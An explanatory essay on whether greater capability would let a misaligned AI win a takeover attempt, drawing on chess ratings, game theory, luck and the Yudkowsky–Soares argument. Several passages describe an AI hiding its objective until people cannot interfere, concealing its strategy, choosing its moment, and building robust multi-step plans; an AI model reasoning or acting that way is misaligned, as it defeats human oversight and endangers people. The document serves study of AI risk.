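# Whether superior capability guarantees success: skill, luck and the outcome of an AI takeover attempt

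## The question and the terms it needs

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize power, causing people to lose control of their own future. Its likelihood depends on whether AI systems would ever attempt it and whether they would succeed. Whether they would succeed raises the old question of how far greater strategic skill determines who wins a contest.

People who argue about this often start from chess. A novice who plays a top chess engine will lose. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimates the odds from Elo ratings, which measure skill from past results so that the gap between two ratings predicts the expected score. Titotal rates at about 1100, Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, at 2853, and the engine Stockfish 14 at about 3549. The gap gives titotal roughly one chance in 1.3 million of beating the engine, and titotal suspects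 the true chance is lower still. Yet the same engine, playing with the same skill, will lose to the novice if it has only a king and pawns, as the neuroscientist Erik Hoel observes in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*.

### Three claims about the abler side

Arguments on this subject often slide between three claims about the more capable agent in a contest:

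- it is more likely to win than its opponent;
- it almost always wins;
- it wins from any starting position.

Let p(c, r) be the abler agent's chance of winning, where c is its lead in capability and r is its starting share of the resources. This notation separates three claims. The abler agent is more likely to win if p is above one half when both sides start with equal resources. It almost always wins if p is close to 1 when c is large and both sides start with equal resources. It wins from any starting position only if p is close to 1 when c is large, however small r is.

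Chess against a novice supports the first two claims and refutes the last. Even the second claim may fail in other games, since in a game with dice the better player may be the favourite and still lose a substantial share of single games. There may also be a ceiling on c. Optimal play is the strategy that secures the best result a player can guarantee against any opponent. Once a player reaches it, more skill cannot improve that guarantee.

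Writers mistake each claim for the other. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur facing a chess grandmaster, and concluded that "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". That is sound for a game that starts with equal pieces. In response, Titotal removed Stockfish's queen and beat it in nine games out of ten. Hoel argues that some positions are lost for any player, but showing that an AI would begin in one of them requires a separate argument about the real world.

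### Capability and resources

Capability is how well an agent chooses actions that bring about its goals across many situations. Of two players given the same chess position, the more capable one finds the winning move more often. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter formalized this idea, as Sotala recounts in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*. Drawing on some 70 existing definitions, they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their model, an agent picks an action at each discrete time step and receives an observation and a reward. Its intelligence is the reward it can collect across all environments in a very broad distribution.

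The measure in that definition is an average, so an agent could have the highest possible score and still fail completely in some particular environment. Because the definition refers to achieving goals, "capable agents succeed" is nearly true by definition unless the comparison holds resources fixed. The fair test is to put each agent in turn in the same position, with the same resources, and compare how well they do.

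Being better on average also leaves room for mistakes. In *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, a player describes spending hours on a puzzle with a friend. Both thought it was a draw, because the opposing king sat in a fortress that no attack could open. Stockfish evaluated the position as a win, but its evaluation fell to a draw when they stepped through its moves one at a time. The two amateurs were right about that position, though Stockfish would still have easily beaten either of them over a full game.

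Resources are what an agent starts with or controls: pieces, money, computers, allies, machines, time. An extra queen is a resource, and so is a month's head start. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves a limited result about their worth. Suppose that every plan open to an agent in one situation is also open to it in another, with the same value and at no extra cost, and that the other situation adds some further plans. Then the best expected value the agent could reach is at least as high in the richer situation:

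sup V(π) over Π₂ ≥ sup V(π) over Π₁, whenever Π₁ ⊆ Π₂.

Here Π₁ and Π₂ are the two sets of plans and V(π) is the expected value of plan π. The conditions matter because real resources are often hard to get and awkward to use. The result also concerns the best plan available, which a weak player may never find. In chess, a stronger player can give odds by starting the game with less material. As a child, titotal received queen odds from a father who played in local tournaments, and still lost many of those games through blunders.

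Capability and resources can't be separated quite cleanly. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, distinguishes intelligence, knowledge, and control, which is the set of actions an agent can carry out with its present permissions, tools and physical access. In Luuk's account, an agent that can neither act on the world nor communicate has almost no effect on it, even with perfect intelligence and knowledge. If we divide these three between capability and resources, control and the facts an agent begins with are resources. Skill in drawing conclusions from those facts, or in choosing which experiment to run next, is part of capability.

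An able agent can also use its capability to gain resources as it goes, for example by earning money or breaking into computers, so r stands for the starting share. Some takeover arguments hardly depend on superior capability. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky supposes that AI systems with "human-like research and planning abilities" coordinate against humanity, and he thinks people would be in trouble even then. Such a case would not show that skill beats resources, because a large group of coordinated AI workers is itself a resource.

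### Luck

Luck is the part of an outcome that the players did not control or could not foresee, such as a roll of the dice in backgammon or the card an opponent happens to hold in poker. It matters less over repeated games. If one player wins 60 per cent of single games, and the games are independent, that player will come out ahead over 101 games about 98 times in 100. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of titotal's post, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, argues that under great uncertainty an advantage in intelligence may count only "on average over a very long time", and that a struggle for the world might happen once. This may not help humanity much, because a single contest can still consist of thousands of smaller decisions, over which luck can average out.

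### Misaligned AI and takeover

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject. For example, a trading system might pursue profit by any means that escapes notice when its developers wanted only lawful profit. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a research tradition that instead defines misalignment by effects, so that a system is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". Researchers in that tradition worry that such a system would have reason to hide its objective until people could no longer interfere. If they are right, the AI, unlike a chess player, would have some say over when the contest begins.

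Misalignment is not in itself an attempt at takeover. The usual reason to expect it to lead to one is that AI systems whose goals conflict with people's may, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts it, "prefer a world where they are fully in control". If an AI gains power, people do not automatically lose an equal amount. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales separates three ways in which people could lose out. AI systems could hold illegitimate power over them, take away their capacity to build decent lives, or leave them without influence over the course of civilisation. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely strong forms of AI power, for which the case is so far speculative.

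### Fast takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI within days to months, too quick for institutions to adapt. For example, a system might match a good researcher in April and outclass every research institute on Earth by June, before a legislature has held its first hearing on it. Definitions vary. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved the term for minutes, hours or days, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, wrote of "weeks or less". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the rapid position more loosely, as years of progress compressed into months or weeks once AI systems do much of AI research themselves.

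Bostrom also introduced the term decisive strategic advantage, in *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's chapter summary for a reading group, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The usual example is the early Cold War. Pimpale recounts in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that for a few years only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and some senior officers favoured a preventive war. Nobody knows whether the lead was decisive. One commenter under Grace's post doubts it, because the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

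Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage by what it lets its holder achieve, so an AI that has one could win by definition. The open question is whether superior capability would produce such an advantage. Grace notes that it might not, because copies of a very capable AI could work for many different owners and together outmatch humanity without ever acting as one side.

### Why the answer matters

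If a capable enough AI is bound to win, safety depends on never building a misaligned one. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call for a halt to all research that could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humanity as a whole at almost every mental task.

If victory is not assured, the outcome also depends on how many computers the AI starts out running on, what it can reach, and who depends on it. Defence matters too. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, Kraus (2025) points to tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories, and to cheap language models that would monitor a stronger system's outputs and emails. The outcome also depends on people's ability to recover. A warning shot, meaning a failed or partial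 attempt that people notice and can respond to, would help them greatly if they survived it in good condition.

Humans might not win even if an AI's takeover attempt fails. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, considers an AI that acts too early, fails to take over and still causes hundreds of millions of deaths. Unlike in chess, both sides can lose, so a low chance of AI victory is less reassuring than it sounds.

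### Four views, and where they part

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a sufficiently superior AI is nearly certain to win from any position it is likely to start in. In a passage Kraus quotes, they compare humanity's prospects to those of "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army. Hoel holds that nobody can win from some positions, and that a lone AI against all of humanity would be in one. A third view, which Sotala traces to Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016), is that the world is so unpredictable that extra intelligence brings little benefit beyond a certain point. A fourth view treats the outcome as a matter of odds and timing, and holds that an AI may have reason to act before it is sure of winning.

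In the notation above, the dispute is over the shape of p(c, r). Yudkowsky and Soares expect p to be near 1 at any realistic r, Hoel expects it to stay near 0 for a lone AI, and the argument from unpredictability implies a limit below 1, however large c is. For someone who thinks in odds, p may be anywhere between these extremes and may change from month to month. Doubters can still expect AI to be very capable. Barak and Edelman, on the blog Windows on Theory, expect AI systems to surpass people in fields including hacking, marketing and parts of scientific discovery, but find the assumptions behind loss of control poorly supported.

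These views differ on four factual questions, and there is evidence on each. One is how large a handicap skill can overcome, which chess played at odds measures, at least for chess. Another is how far chance and hidden weaknesses limit a superior player. Games with dice and concealed cards provide direct evidence on this, as do deliberate searches for flaws in superhuman programs.

War and conquest are closer to an AI takeover attempt but much harder to interpret. In the comments on Grace's post, one person cites Cortés and Pizarro, who overthrew empires with a few hundred men each, as proof of what a small, better-equipped force can do. Others reply that disease and large numbers of local allies contributed much to their victories. A later commenter answers that an AI would find human allies too. The disagreement depends on whether the Spaniards were lucky to find those allies or won them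 through skill.

Bostrom argues that a faster takeoff widens the gap between the leading AI project and the rest. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wrote a dissent for Grace's post, answers that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, records the related argument that physical and infrastructural limits will slow any takeoff, giving society time to observe, debate and respond. Luuk thinks the main limit on speed is the time experiments take, which a cleverer experimenter can't shorten, but concedes that this limit is much weaker where the decisive steps are purely digital.

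## What theory guarantees the better player

Mathematicians have proved what a perfect player can force in certain kinds of game. Most of these theorems assume two players with known rules and directly opposed interests, so they don't describe a struggle between an AI and humanity. They are still useful, because some sweeping claims about what skill can do are false even in noughts and crosses.

### Games with no chance and nothing hidden

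In 1913 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo asked whether one could define the value of any chess position "in a mathematically objective manner", as MacTutor's *Mathematics and Chess* recounts. The answer, now called Zermelo's theorem, is that either White can force a win, or Black can, or each side can force at least a draw. A player can force a result if they have a complete plan, called a strategy, that includes a reply to every move the opponent might make and achieves the result against anyone. *On Zermelo's theorem* (Amir and Evstigneev, 2016) proves the same for every two-player game with alternating moves and a limited number of stages.

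The usual proof works backwards from the final positions, where the result is known. One move earlier, the player to move can choose the best result available, and that result is the position's value. Repeating this step gives every position a value, including the starting position, whose value is the value of the game.

Zermelo did not argue this way. *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (Schwalbe and Walker, 1997) shows that he mainly wanted to know how many moves a winning player would need, and that his proof had a gap. László Kalmár closed the gap in the late 1920s by showing that a player who can force a win can do so without repeating a position. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (Seven, 2026) proves that this also holds under the actual rules of chess, so the rule that makes repeated positions a draw has no effect on who can win. Schwalbe and Walker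 also correct a version of the theorem in which whoever moves first cannot lose, since the theorem does not rule out a forced win for Black in chess.

The value of noughts and crosses is a draw. A careful ten-year-old can learn to play it optimally, and then no opponent, however intelligent, can beat the child. But optimal play guarantees only the value of the game, so the child can't force a win either. If the opponent started with marks in the centre and a corner, the child would lose to good play even without making a mistake.

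Zermelo's theorem proves that an optimal strategy exists but gives no method for finding it, as *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Decision in Computer Chess* (2011) points out, so finding one takes computation. Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) proved that checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, is a draw with perfect play, after dozens of computers had worked on it almost continuously since 1989. This was feasible partly because a typical checkers position offers only about three moves, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved that Othello, with around 10²⁸ positions, is also a draw. Both are what Takizawa calls weak solutions, which give a strategy that secures the draw from the usual starting position but don't cover every position that could arise. Chess remains unsolved, though in September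 2026 Elon Musk was still predicting a full solution, according to Dornbusch (2026), in *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*.

In 1992 the human champion Marion Tinsley beat Chinook, a program that later played a key part in solving checkers. IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers Solved* (2007) explains that today even a flawless player would have no chance of winning against a perfect program. The same would be true of a superintelligence. ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers* (2007) notes that the program can win only if its opponent makes a losing mistake. So in at least one game, the abler side has no chance of winning, however able it is, if the other side plays optimally.

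That condition is hard to meet. Othello programs were superhuman before anyone solved the game, and Takizawa stresses that superhuman chess and Go programs don't play perfectly either. People are further from optimal play than these programs, so a more capable player has plenty of room to beat them.

### Simultaneous choices and the minimax theorem

Zermelo's theorem does not extend to games in which players choose at the same time. In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) observes that neither player has a winning strategy, because any fixed choice loses to one of the opponent's two choices.

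In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann showed that players can recover a guarantee by randomising. His minimax theorem covers two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, with finitely many strategies. Every such game has a value v. One player can secure an average of at least v against any opponent, and the opponent can hold that player to v:

max over x of min over y of U(x, y) = min over y of max over x of U(x, y) = v.

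Here x and y are the probabilities with which the two players choose among their strategies, and U is the average winnings of the player who chooses x.

Suppose the loser at matching pennies pays the winner a penny. If the player who wants a match shows heads with probability p, and the opponent shows heads with probability q, that player's average winnings per round are

(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

When p is one half, this is zero whatever q is. A person who tosses a fair coin for every choice therefore breaks even on average against any opponent, however intelligent, as long as the opponent cannot see or predict the toss. People who try to randomise in their heads tend to fall into patterns that a good predictor can exploit. If someone shows heads 60 per cent of the time, an opponent who notices can show tails every time and win a fifth of a penny per round on average.

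A weaker player can do unusually well in matching pennies because the optimal strategy is so easy to find and carry out. Nobody knows the optimal strategy for a war, or even whether a war is enough like a finite zero-sum game to have one.

### Playing against the opponent's mistakes

Optimal play can miss chances to profit from a weak opponent's mistakes. A player who chooses heads or tails by tossing a coin breaks even on average, whether the opponent is a genius or a child who always shows heads. Showing heads every time would win a penny a round from that child. Exploitative play means choosing moves to take advantage of the mistakes a particular opponent is likely to make, at the risk of doing worse against a perfect one.

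Knowing how an opponent tends to make mistakes matters most to a player who is losing. If your opponent at noughts and crosses has two lines that each need one more mark, you can block only one. A perfect solver rates all your moves equally, because they all lose. Against a tired opponent, blocking one line is better than blocking neither, since it leaves only one winning square to notice, but you need a model of the opponent's mistakes to see this, because game values alone give no reason to prefer the block. A chess engine that starts without a queen needs such a model too, and programmers have trained some engines specifically for these handicap games.

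A lost position is one that a perfect opponent would win, so a player in one may still escape against an imperfect opponent. The chance of escape depends on how imperfect the opponent is and how well the losing player can predict the opponent's errors.

*Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* (Ismail 2022; Ismail now publishes under the name Seven) uses more than a billion chess moves to study how real players win. Ismail writes that the engine's preferred moves often lead to draws at the top level, because elite players prepare with engines and already know those moves. Ismail gave each player a score that combined results with accuracy, measuring inaccuracy as the points a player would be expected to lose through errors. In elite games, Bobby Fischer lost an expected 0.75 points a game this way and Magnus Carlsen 0.66, yet the two had the same overall score.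 Ismail suggests that Fischer's moves provoked more errors from opponents. That may be right, but Ismail did not adjust the grandmasters' scores for the strength of their opponents, so Fischer may just have faced weaker players.

An attack that shouldn't work can also succeed because the defender runs out of time. In a model by Seven, a player chooses between a safe move worth nothing and an attack that wins unless the defender has prepared the right reply. In one example, the attack and the defence each take four units of analysis. The attacker completes two units per period, while the defender completes one for each period the attacker spends thinking, plus one afterwards. The attack is ready after two periods, and if the attacker moves then, the defender can complete only three units in total. If the attacker waits a third period, the defender can complete all four and the attack fails.

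If both sides had unlimited time, the attack would be worth nothing. The model is simple, with a single exchange in which each side can see how prepared the other is, but it shows why the value of a game can be a poor guide to the outcome when time is limited. A faster player can succeed even with a plan that has a good counter.

### What an Elo rating predicts

None of these theorems gives the odds between two imperfect players. Chess players estimate them with Elo ratings. A player whose rating exceeds the opponent's by D points has an expected score per game of

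E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. For a player rated 70 points below the opponent, D is −70, 10^(70/400) is about 1.5, and E is 1/2.5, or 40 per cent. A 400-point lead gives 1/1.1, or 91 per cent, and an 800-point lead gives 1/1.01, or 99 per cent. An expected score differs from a chance of winning, since 91 per cent could mean 82 wins and 18 draws in a hundred games.

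Gilbert and Wells (2018), in *Ludometrics*, describe a model with the same mathematical form. Each player has a fixed level of skill, performance varies around that level from game to game, and whoever performs better on the day wins. The exact curve depends on how one assumes performance varies. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 rating points for each player gives nearly the same predictions as the Elo formula for ordinary gaps, and very different ones for huge gaps:

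| Rating deficit | Weaker player's expected score, Elo formula | Weaker player's expected score, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 40% | 40% |
| 400 | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 800 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 2,449 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 420 million billion |

The last row shows the gap between titotal and Stockfish 14. Nobody could play enough games at that gap to find out which curve is more accurate. The figure of one in 1.3 million therefore comes almost entirely from the choice of formula, and using it to estimate humanity's chances against a superintelligence is a much larger extrapolation.

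Large upsets happen. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) presents a game in which Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, a young Thai player, beat the grandmaster Andrey Esipenko. If we put Esipenko at 2700, the usual threshold for a "super-grandmaster", the formula gives the lower-rated player an expected score of 0.8 per cent. One such win among many games is not evidence against the formula. Ratings also reflect past results, so a young player who is improving rapidly may be stronger than his rating.

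Ratings assume that both players start on equal terms and play the same game in which they earned their ratings. A chess rating earned with a full set of pieces doesn't directly predict results without a queen, and it predicts nothing about diplomacy. In the notation p(c, r), the Elo formula describes how p changes with c while r stays equal. It also assumes that results are mostly transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Gilbert and Wells point out that in some games C usually beats A. A strong all-round player may then have a bad matchup against someone with a lower rating, which one number per player can't represent.

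### Where luck comes from

Gilbert and Wells treat luck as the part of players' results that differences in skill don't explain. They reject a narrower definition of luck as only what lies outside any player's control. Under that definition, neither rock-paper-scissors nor chess would involve any luck, yet novices often beat experienced players at rock-paper-scissors and rarely do at chess.

Dice and shuffled cards are the obvious sources of luck in games. Simultaneous choice is another, because players who try to be unpredictable make the result close to random. Complexity can also create luck. Gilbert and Wells borrow an example from a book on game design in which one player picks an eight-digit number and the other has ten seconds to name the digit of π at that position. The game has no dice or hidden information, but a human player has to guess. Chess is also too complex for anyone to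 calculate fully, so it contains some of this luck. They estimate that a player choosing moves at random would beat Carlsen "once every few heat-deaths of the universe". They also count matchmaking as a source of luck, since a player's result may depend on which opponent they face.

Greater capability should affect these sources of luck differently. Luck that comes from complexity shrinks as players get better at calculating. A computer with a stored table of digits, for example, would win the π game every time. More intelligence doesn't change the odds of a fair die, although an able player may find a plan that depends less on the roll. It also doesn't help at matching pennies against an opponent who randomises optimally. How far chance protects the weaker side therefore depends on whether events are truly random or merely too complicated for people to predict.

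Gilbert and Wells also measured luck. One of their measures is

luck = 1 / (1 + σ²),

where σ² is the variance in skill among the players, in units where each player's performance has a variance of 1 from game to game. If everyone is equally skilled, luck is 1. As skill levels spread out, it falls towards 0. They estimated 0.59 for professional Go, 0.64 for top-level chess, 0.68 to 0.76 for American professional basketball, and 0.90 for baseball. For the card game *Race for the Galaxy* the figure was 0.998, which means that knowing who was playing told them almost nothing about who would win.

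These numbers depend on the group of players as much as on the game. Leading chess players are close in skill, so small variations in form decide many of their games. If a much stronger player joined them, measured luck would fall even though the rules had not changed. The figure of 0.64 for human chess is therefore a poor guide to games between a person and an engine. Backgammon and poker provide better evidence, because programs play both at a superhuman level.

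In a game with several players, someone using a clearly better strategy can still be likely to lose. Furtado (2020), in *Contributions of Talent, Perspective, Context and Luck to Success*, simulated 100,000 games of Risk, a board game of conquest decided partly by dice. Each game had six players, each randomly assigned one of three strategies. If strategy made no difference, players using each strategy would have won about a third of the games. Players using the best strategy, which concentrates armies on a single target, won 53 per cent. But an average game had two such players, so each won only about 26 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent for a player chosen at random. Furtado's strategies were crude and differed in only two decisions, so a highly skilled player might do much better.

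### Rounds, chains and repeated tries

The way a contest is put together can magnify or shrink the effect of luck. Take a player who wins each round with probability 0.55, and assume that the rounds are independent. The chance of winning a best-of-101 match is the chance of winning at least 51 rounds if they play all 101:

Σ (k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.84.

In a best-of-1,001 match it is more than 99.9 per cent.

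A plan in which every step must work can fail more often than not even when each step is very reliable. If the plan has 20 independent steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, the whole plan has about a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰). For the plan to have a 95 per cent chance, each step would need to succeed about 99.7 per cent of the time.

Repeated tries favour the attacker. If a defence has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each of twenty independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent.

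Real plans can mix these structures. If each of the twenty steps in the chain allows a second try at the same odds, each step succeeds 99.75 per cent of the time, and the plan's chance of success rises from 36 per cent to about 95 per cent. This is a reason to doubt estimates that multiply together the probabilities of each step in an imagined AI takeover. An able planner would look for plans with few essential steps and keep alternatives ready.

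Independence matters just as much. If all twenty attempts rely on the same software flaw, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the flaw exists and would make any attempt work, the chance of at least one success is still only 10 per cent. The figure of 88 per cent also assumes that the attacker can carry on after as many as nineteen failures, but the first attempt might alert the defenders, who could then shut the attacker down.

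### No free lunch

People sometimes cite mathematical theorems as proof that an AI could not be generally superior to humans. One is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search and optimisation in 1997. Any two search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, as long as neither looks in the same place twice.

For example, suppose there are three closed boxes, each of which may or may not contain a prize. If all eight arrangements are equally likely, you learn nothing about the unopened boxes from the ones you have opened, so you do equally well on average whatever order you open them in. But if neighbouring boxes usually have the same contents, a searcher who notices this will do better than one who doesn't.

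The no-free-lunch theorem averages over every possible problem, and most of those have no pattern to find. The actual world has many patterns. If the theorem ruled out general superiority in practice, it would also rule out people being better problem-solvers than mice. It does establish that no method can excel at every conceivable problem, but concern about AI doesn't require such a method. The theorem also has mathematical exceptions. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists it together with a "free lunch" in coevolution, where candidate players improve by competing with one another. In that setting, some methods for producing a champion do better than others even when averaged over all problems.

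### Ismail's theorem on superhuman AI

A more recent result concerns contests between people and machines directly. Ismail (2024), in *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence*, proved that four assumptions can't all be true together:

- the person is rational and chooses the best available action;
- the machine cannot predict the person's strategic choices;
- the person has access to the machine's strategy;
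- the machine is superhuman in general-sum games as well as zero-sum ones.

General-sum games include those in which both sides can gain or both can lose. Any three of the assumptions are consistent with one another.

Matching pennies illustrates the conflict. If a person can see the probabilities of the machine choosing heads or tails, and the machine can't predict the person, the person can exploit any bias in its play. The machine can't win more than it loses on average, so it isn't superhuman at that game.

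People may still be at risk. King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024) explains that an AI may outperform people in all possible games if those people are predictable, don't know how to choose their best action, or can't access or understand the AI's strategy. A misaligned AI would have good reason to conceal its strategy, and people might fail to understand that strategy even with full access to the system. Large amounts of data about human behaviour could also make people easier to predict.

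Ismail's standard for a superhuman machine is also stricter than a takeover would require. An AI that could only break even against people at matching pennies would fail it, but might still be far better than people at hacking, persuasion and planning.

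## The view that enough superiority makes victory near certain

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity, and that people can know this without knowing how it would win. They make the case in "We'd Lose", the sixth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and answer objections on the book's website. According to the site's *Resources for Chapter 6*, the chapter's topics include how an AI could threaten anyone from inside a computer and whether it would need a long time to gain a decisive technological lead.

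They do not claim certainty. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that people will die "with very high probability" unless governments intervene, and they allow for miracles. *The Problem* (2025), published by their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent without an aggressive policy response. Kraus recounts that Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. These figures also allow for the chance that nobody builds such a system or that it turns out to be harmless, so they imply an even higher chance that an AI would win if a conflict happened.

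### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

The reasoning goes back to Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). In it, a weak chess player watches Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". The watcher can only guess at the best move in each position, and would make the same guess whether it was Kasparov's turn or Mr. G's. Believing that Kasparov is the better player lets the watcher predict that he will win, though it doesn't help predict any single move. If Mr. G wins, that counts against the belief.

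Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict a single turn but is confident of arriving. This confidence depends on believing that the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

One commenter saw nothing strange in this, since people can predict how warm a thermostat will keep a room without being able to predict when the heating will come on. Another asked whether gravity is a genius, because a pinball always ends up in the hole. A third answered that if you know the odds of each bounce, you can work out where the ball will end up. But knowing the odds a weak player would give to each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to tell you who will win, because you also need to know that Kasparov is trying to win.

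In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to AI. They couldn't predict the moves of Stockfish 17 without being at least as good at chess, but they could easily predict that it would beat them. The smarter an AI is, they write, "the easier it is to predict that they'll reach whatever destination" it is steering towards. Written out in steps, the argument is:

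1. A more capable agent chooses actions that serve its goals better.
2. People who could foresee all of those actions would be as capable as the agent, so they can't foresee and block them all.
3. People should therefore expect the agent to reach its goals, even if they can't say how.
4. A misaligned superintelligence would have goals that conflict with human survival or control.
5. People should therefore expect to lose.

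### What a surprising move tells you

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the older name for this state of mind, in which the more intelligent an agent is, the less sure we are of its exact actions and the more sure we are of the outcome. The term is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The editor John Campbell told Vinge "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else" when he rejected Vinge's attempt at a story about a human with amplified intelligence.

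Arbital illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. In any position, you have the same expectations about both players' next move, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

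The two also differ in what a surprise means. Suppose Deep Blue plays a move z that you thought very unlikely. It chose z because its search rated z above every other legal move y:

EU[z] > EU[y] for every y ≠ z,

where EU is its estimate of the chance of winning. That includes the move you thought was best. Most likely, z has a strength that you missed, so you should now expect to do worse than you did a moment ago. If RandomBlue plays z, the move is probably as bad as it looks, and your prospects have improved. Yudkowsky and Soares put it in a footnote: a surprising move from a better player reveals a fact about the consequences of the rules that you didn't know.

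How much a surprising chess move should worry you depends on how far you trust the player's skill. A beginner who seems to give away a queen has usually blundered. The chess engine Stockfish has earned more trust over a huge number of games, though it can still misjudge a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold a draw. No AI has a record of defeating civilisations, so confidence in an AI's unseen plans would have to come from its record at related tasks, such as breaking into computers or designing molecules.

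Arbital also notes that the reasoning can fail in a very simple, closed domain, because people may already know the optimal play. A careful ten-year-old, for example, can avoid losing at noughts and crosses against any opponent. The second argument for near-certain victory depends on the fact that the world is neither simple nor closed.

### Moves the weaker side doesn't know exist

MIRI argues that people facing a superintelligence would be worse off than a losing chess player, who knows every legal move, because they could anticipate a hundred lines of attack "and still not have scratched the surface". It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls the world "a larger chess board" on which machines may one day look further ahead than people.

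Most of the unknown moves would be new technologies. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess many of the next century's inventions. MIRI compares the contest to a modern army fighting one from the 11th century, whose commanders, however good, could not have planned for aircraft. Yudkowsky and Soares apply their distinction between moves and outcomes to technology in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, where they say it is hard to predict which technologies a superintelligence would develop, but easier to predict that those technologies would work close to physical limits.

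They use biology to show how far present engineering is from those limits. Algae are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, and they can double their numbers in less than a day. Natural selection produced them without foresight, through small changes that each had to be useful on their own. It also left obvious flaws. The nerve from a giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the neck, around an artery near the heart and back up again, about fifteen feet in all. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. A designer who could make several changes at once should be able to do better.

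The physicist Richard Feynman reasoned in a similar way in 1959, when he calculated that every book ever written could fit into a speck of material about an eighth of a millimetre wide. The storage element in a current memory card is about five times as wide and holds one fifty-seventh as much, so engineers have made much progress towards the limit he derived from basic physics. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that showing something to be physically possible is "no proof that engineers will be able to do it".

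Time is a further obstacle. MIRI's minimum picture of a superintelligence is a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, which gives them about two hundred years of thought every week. But MIRI accepts that technology would not advance 10,000 times faster, just as a car that is a hundred times faster doesn't make a shopping trip a hundred times shorter. Suppose physical tests take up a tenth of a project and thinking takes up the rest. If thinking becomes 10,000 times faster and the tests don't speed up, the project goes faster by a factor of

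1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10,000) ≈ 10.

To gain much more, the AI would have to cut down the testing. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* suggests simulating more, running many rough tests in parallel, combining tests and separating the results afterwards, or building faster equipment. Human laboratories already do all of these, so these methods would surely help, though how much probably varies a great deal between, say, writing software and testing a drug on living tissue.

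A wide choice of options favours the side that searches better, but the best plan available may still lose. A chess player with only a king left usually has several legal moves, none of which can win. New technology could also help the defenders, if they had AI systems they could trust. Malo Bourgon of MIRI put the view more cautiously on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that an AI as far above people as people are above ants would "in principle, probably have a decisive advantage".

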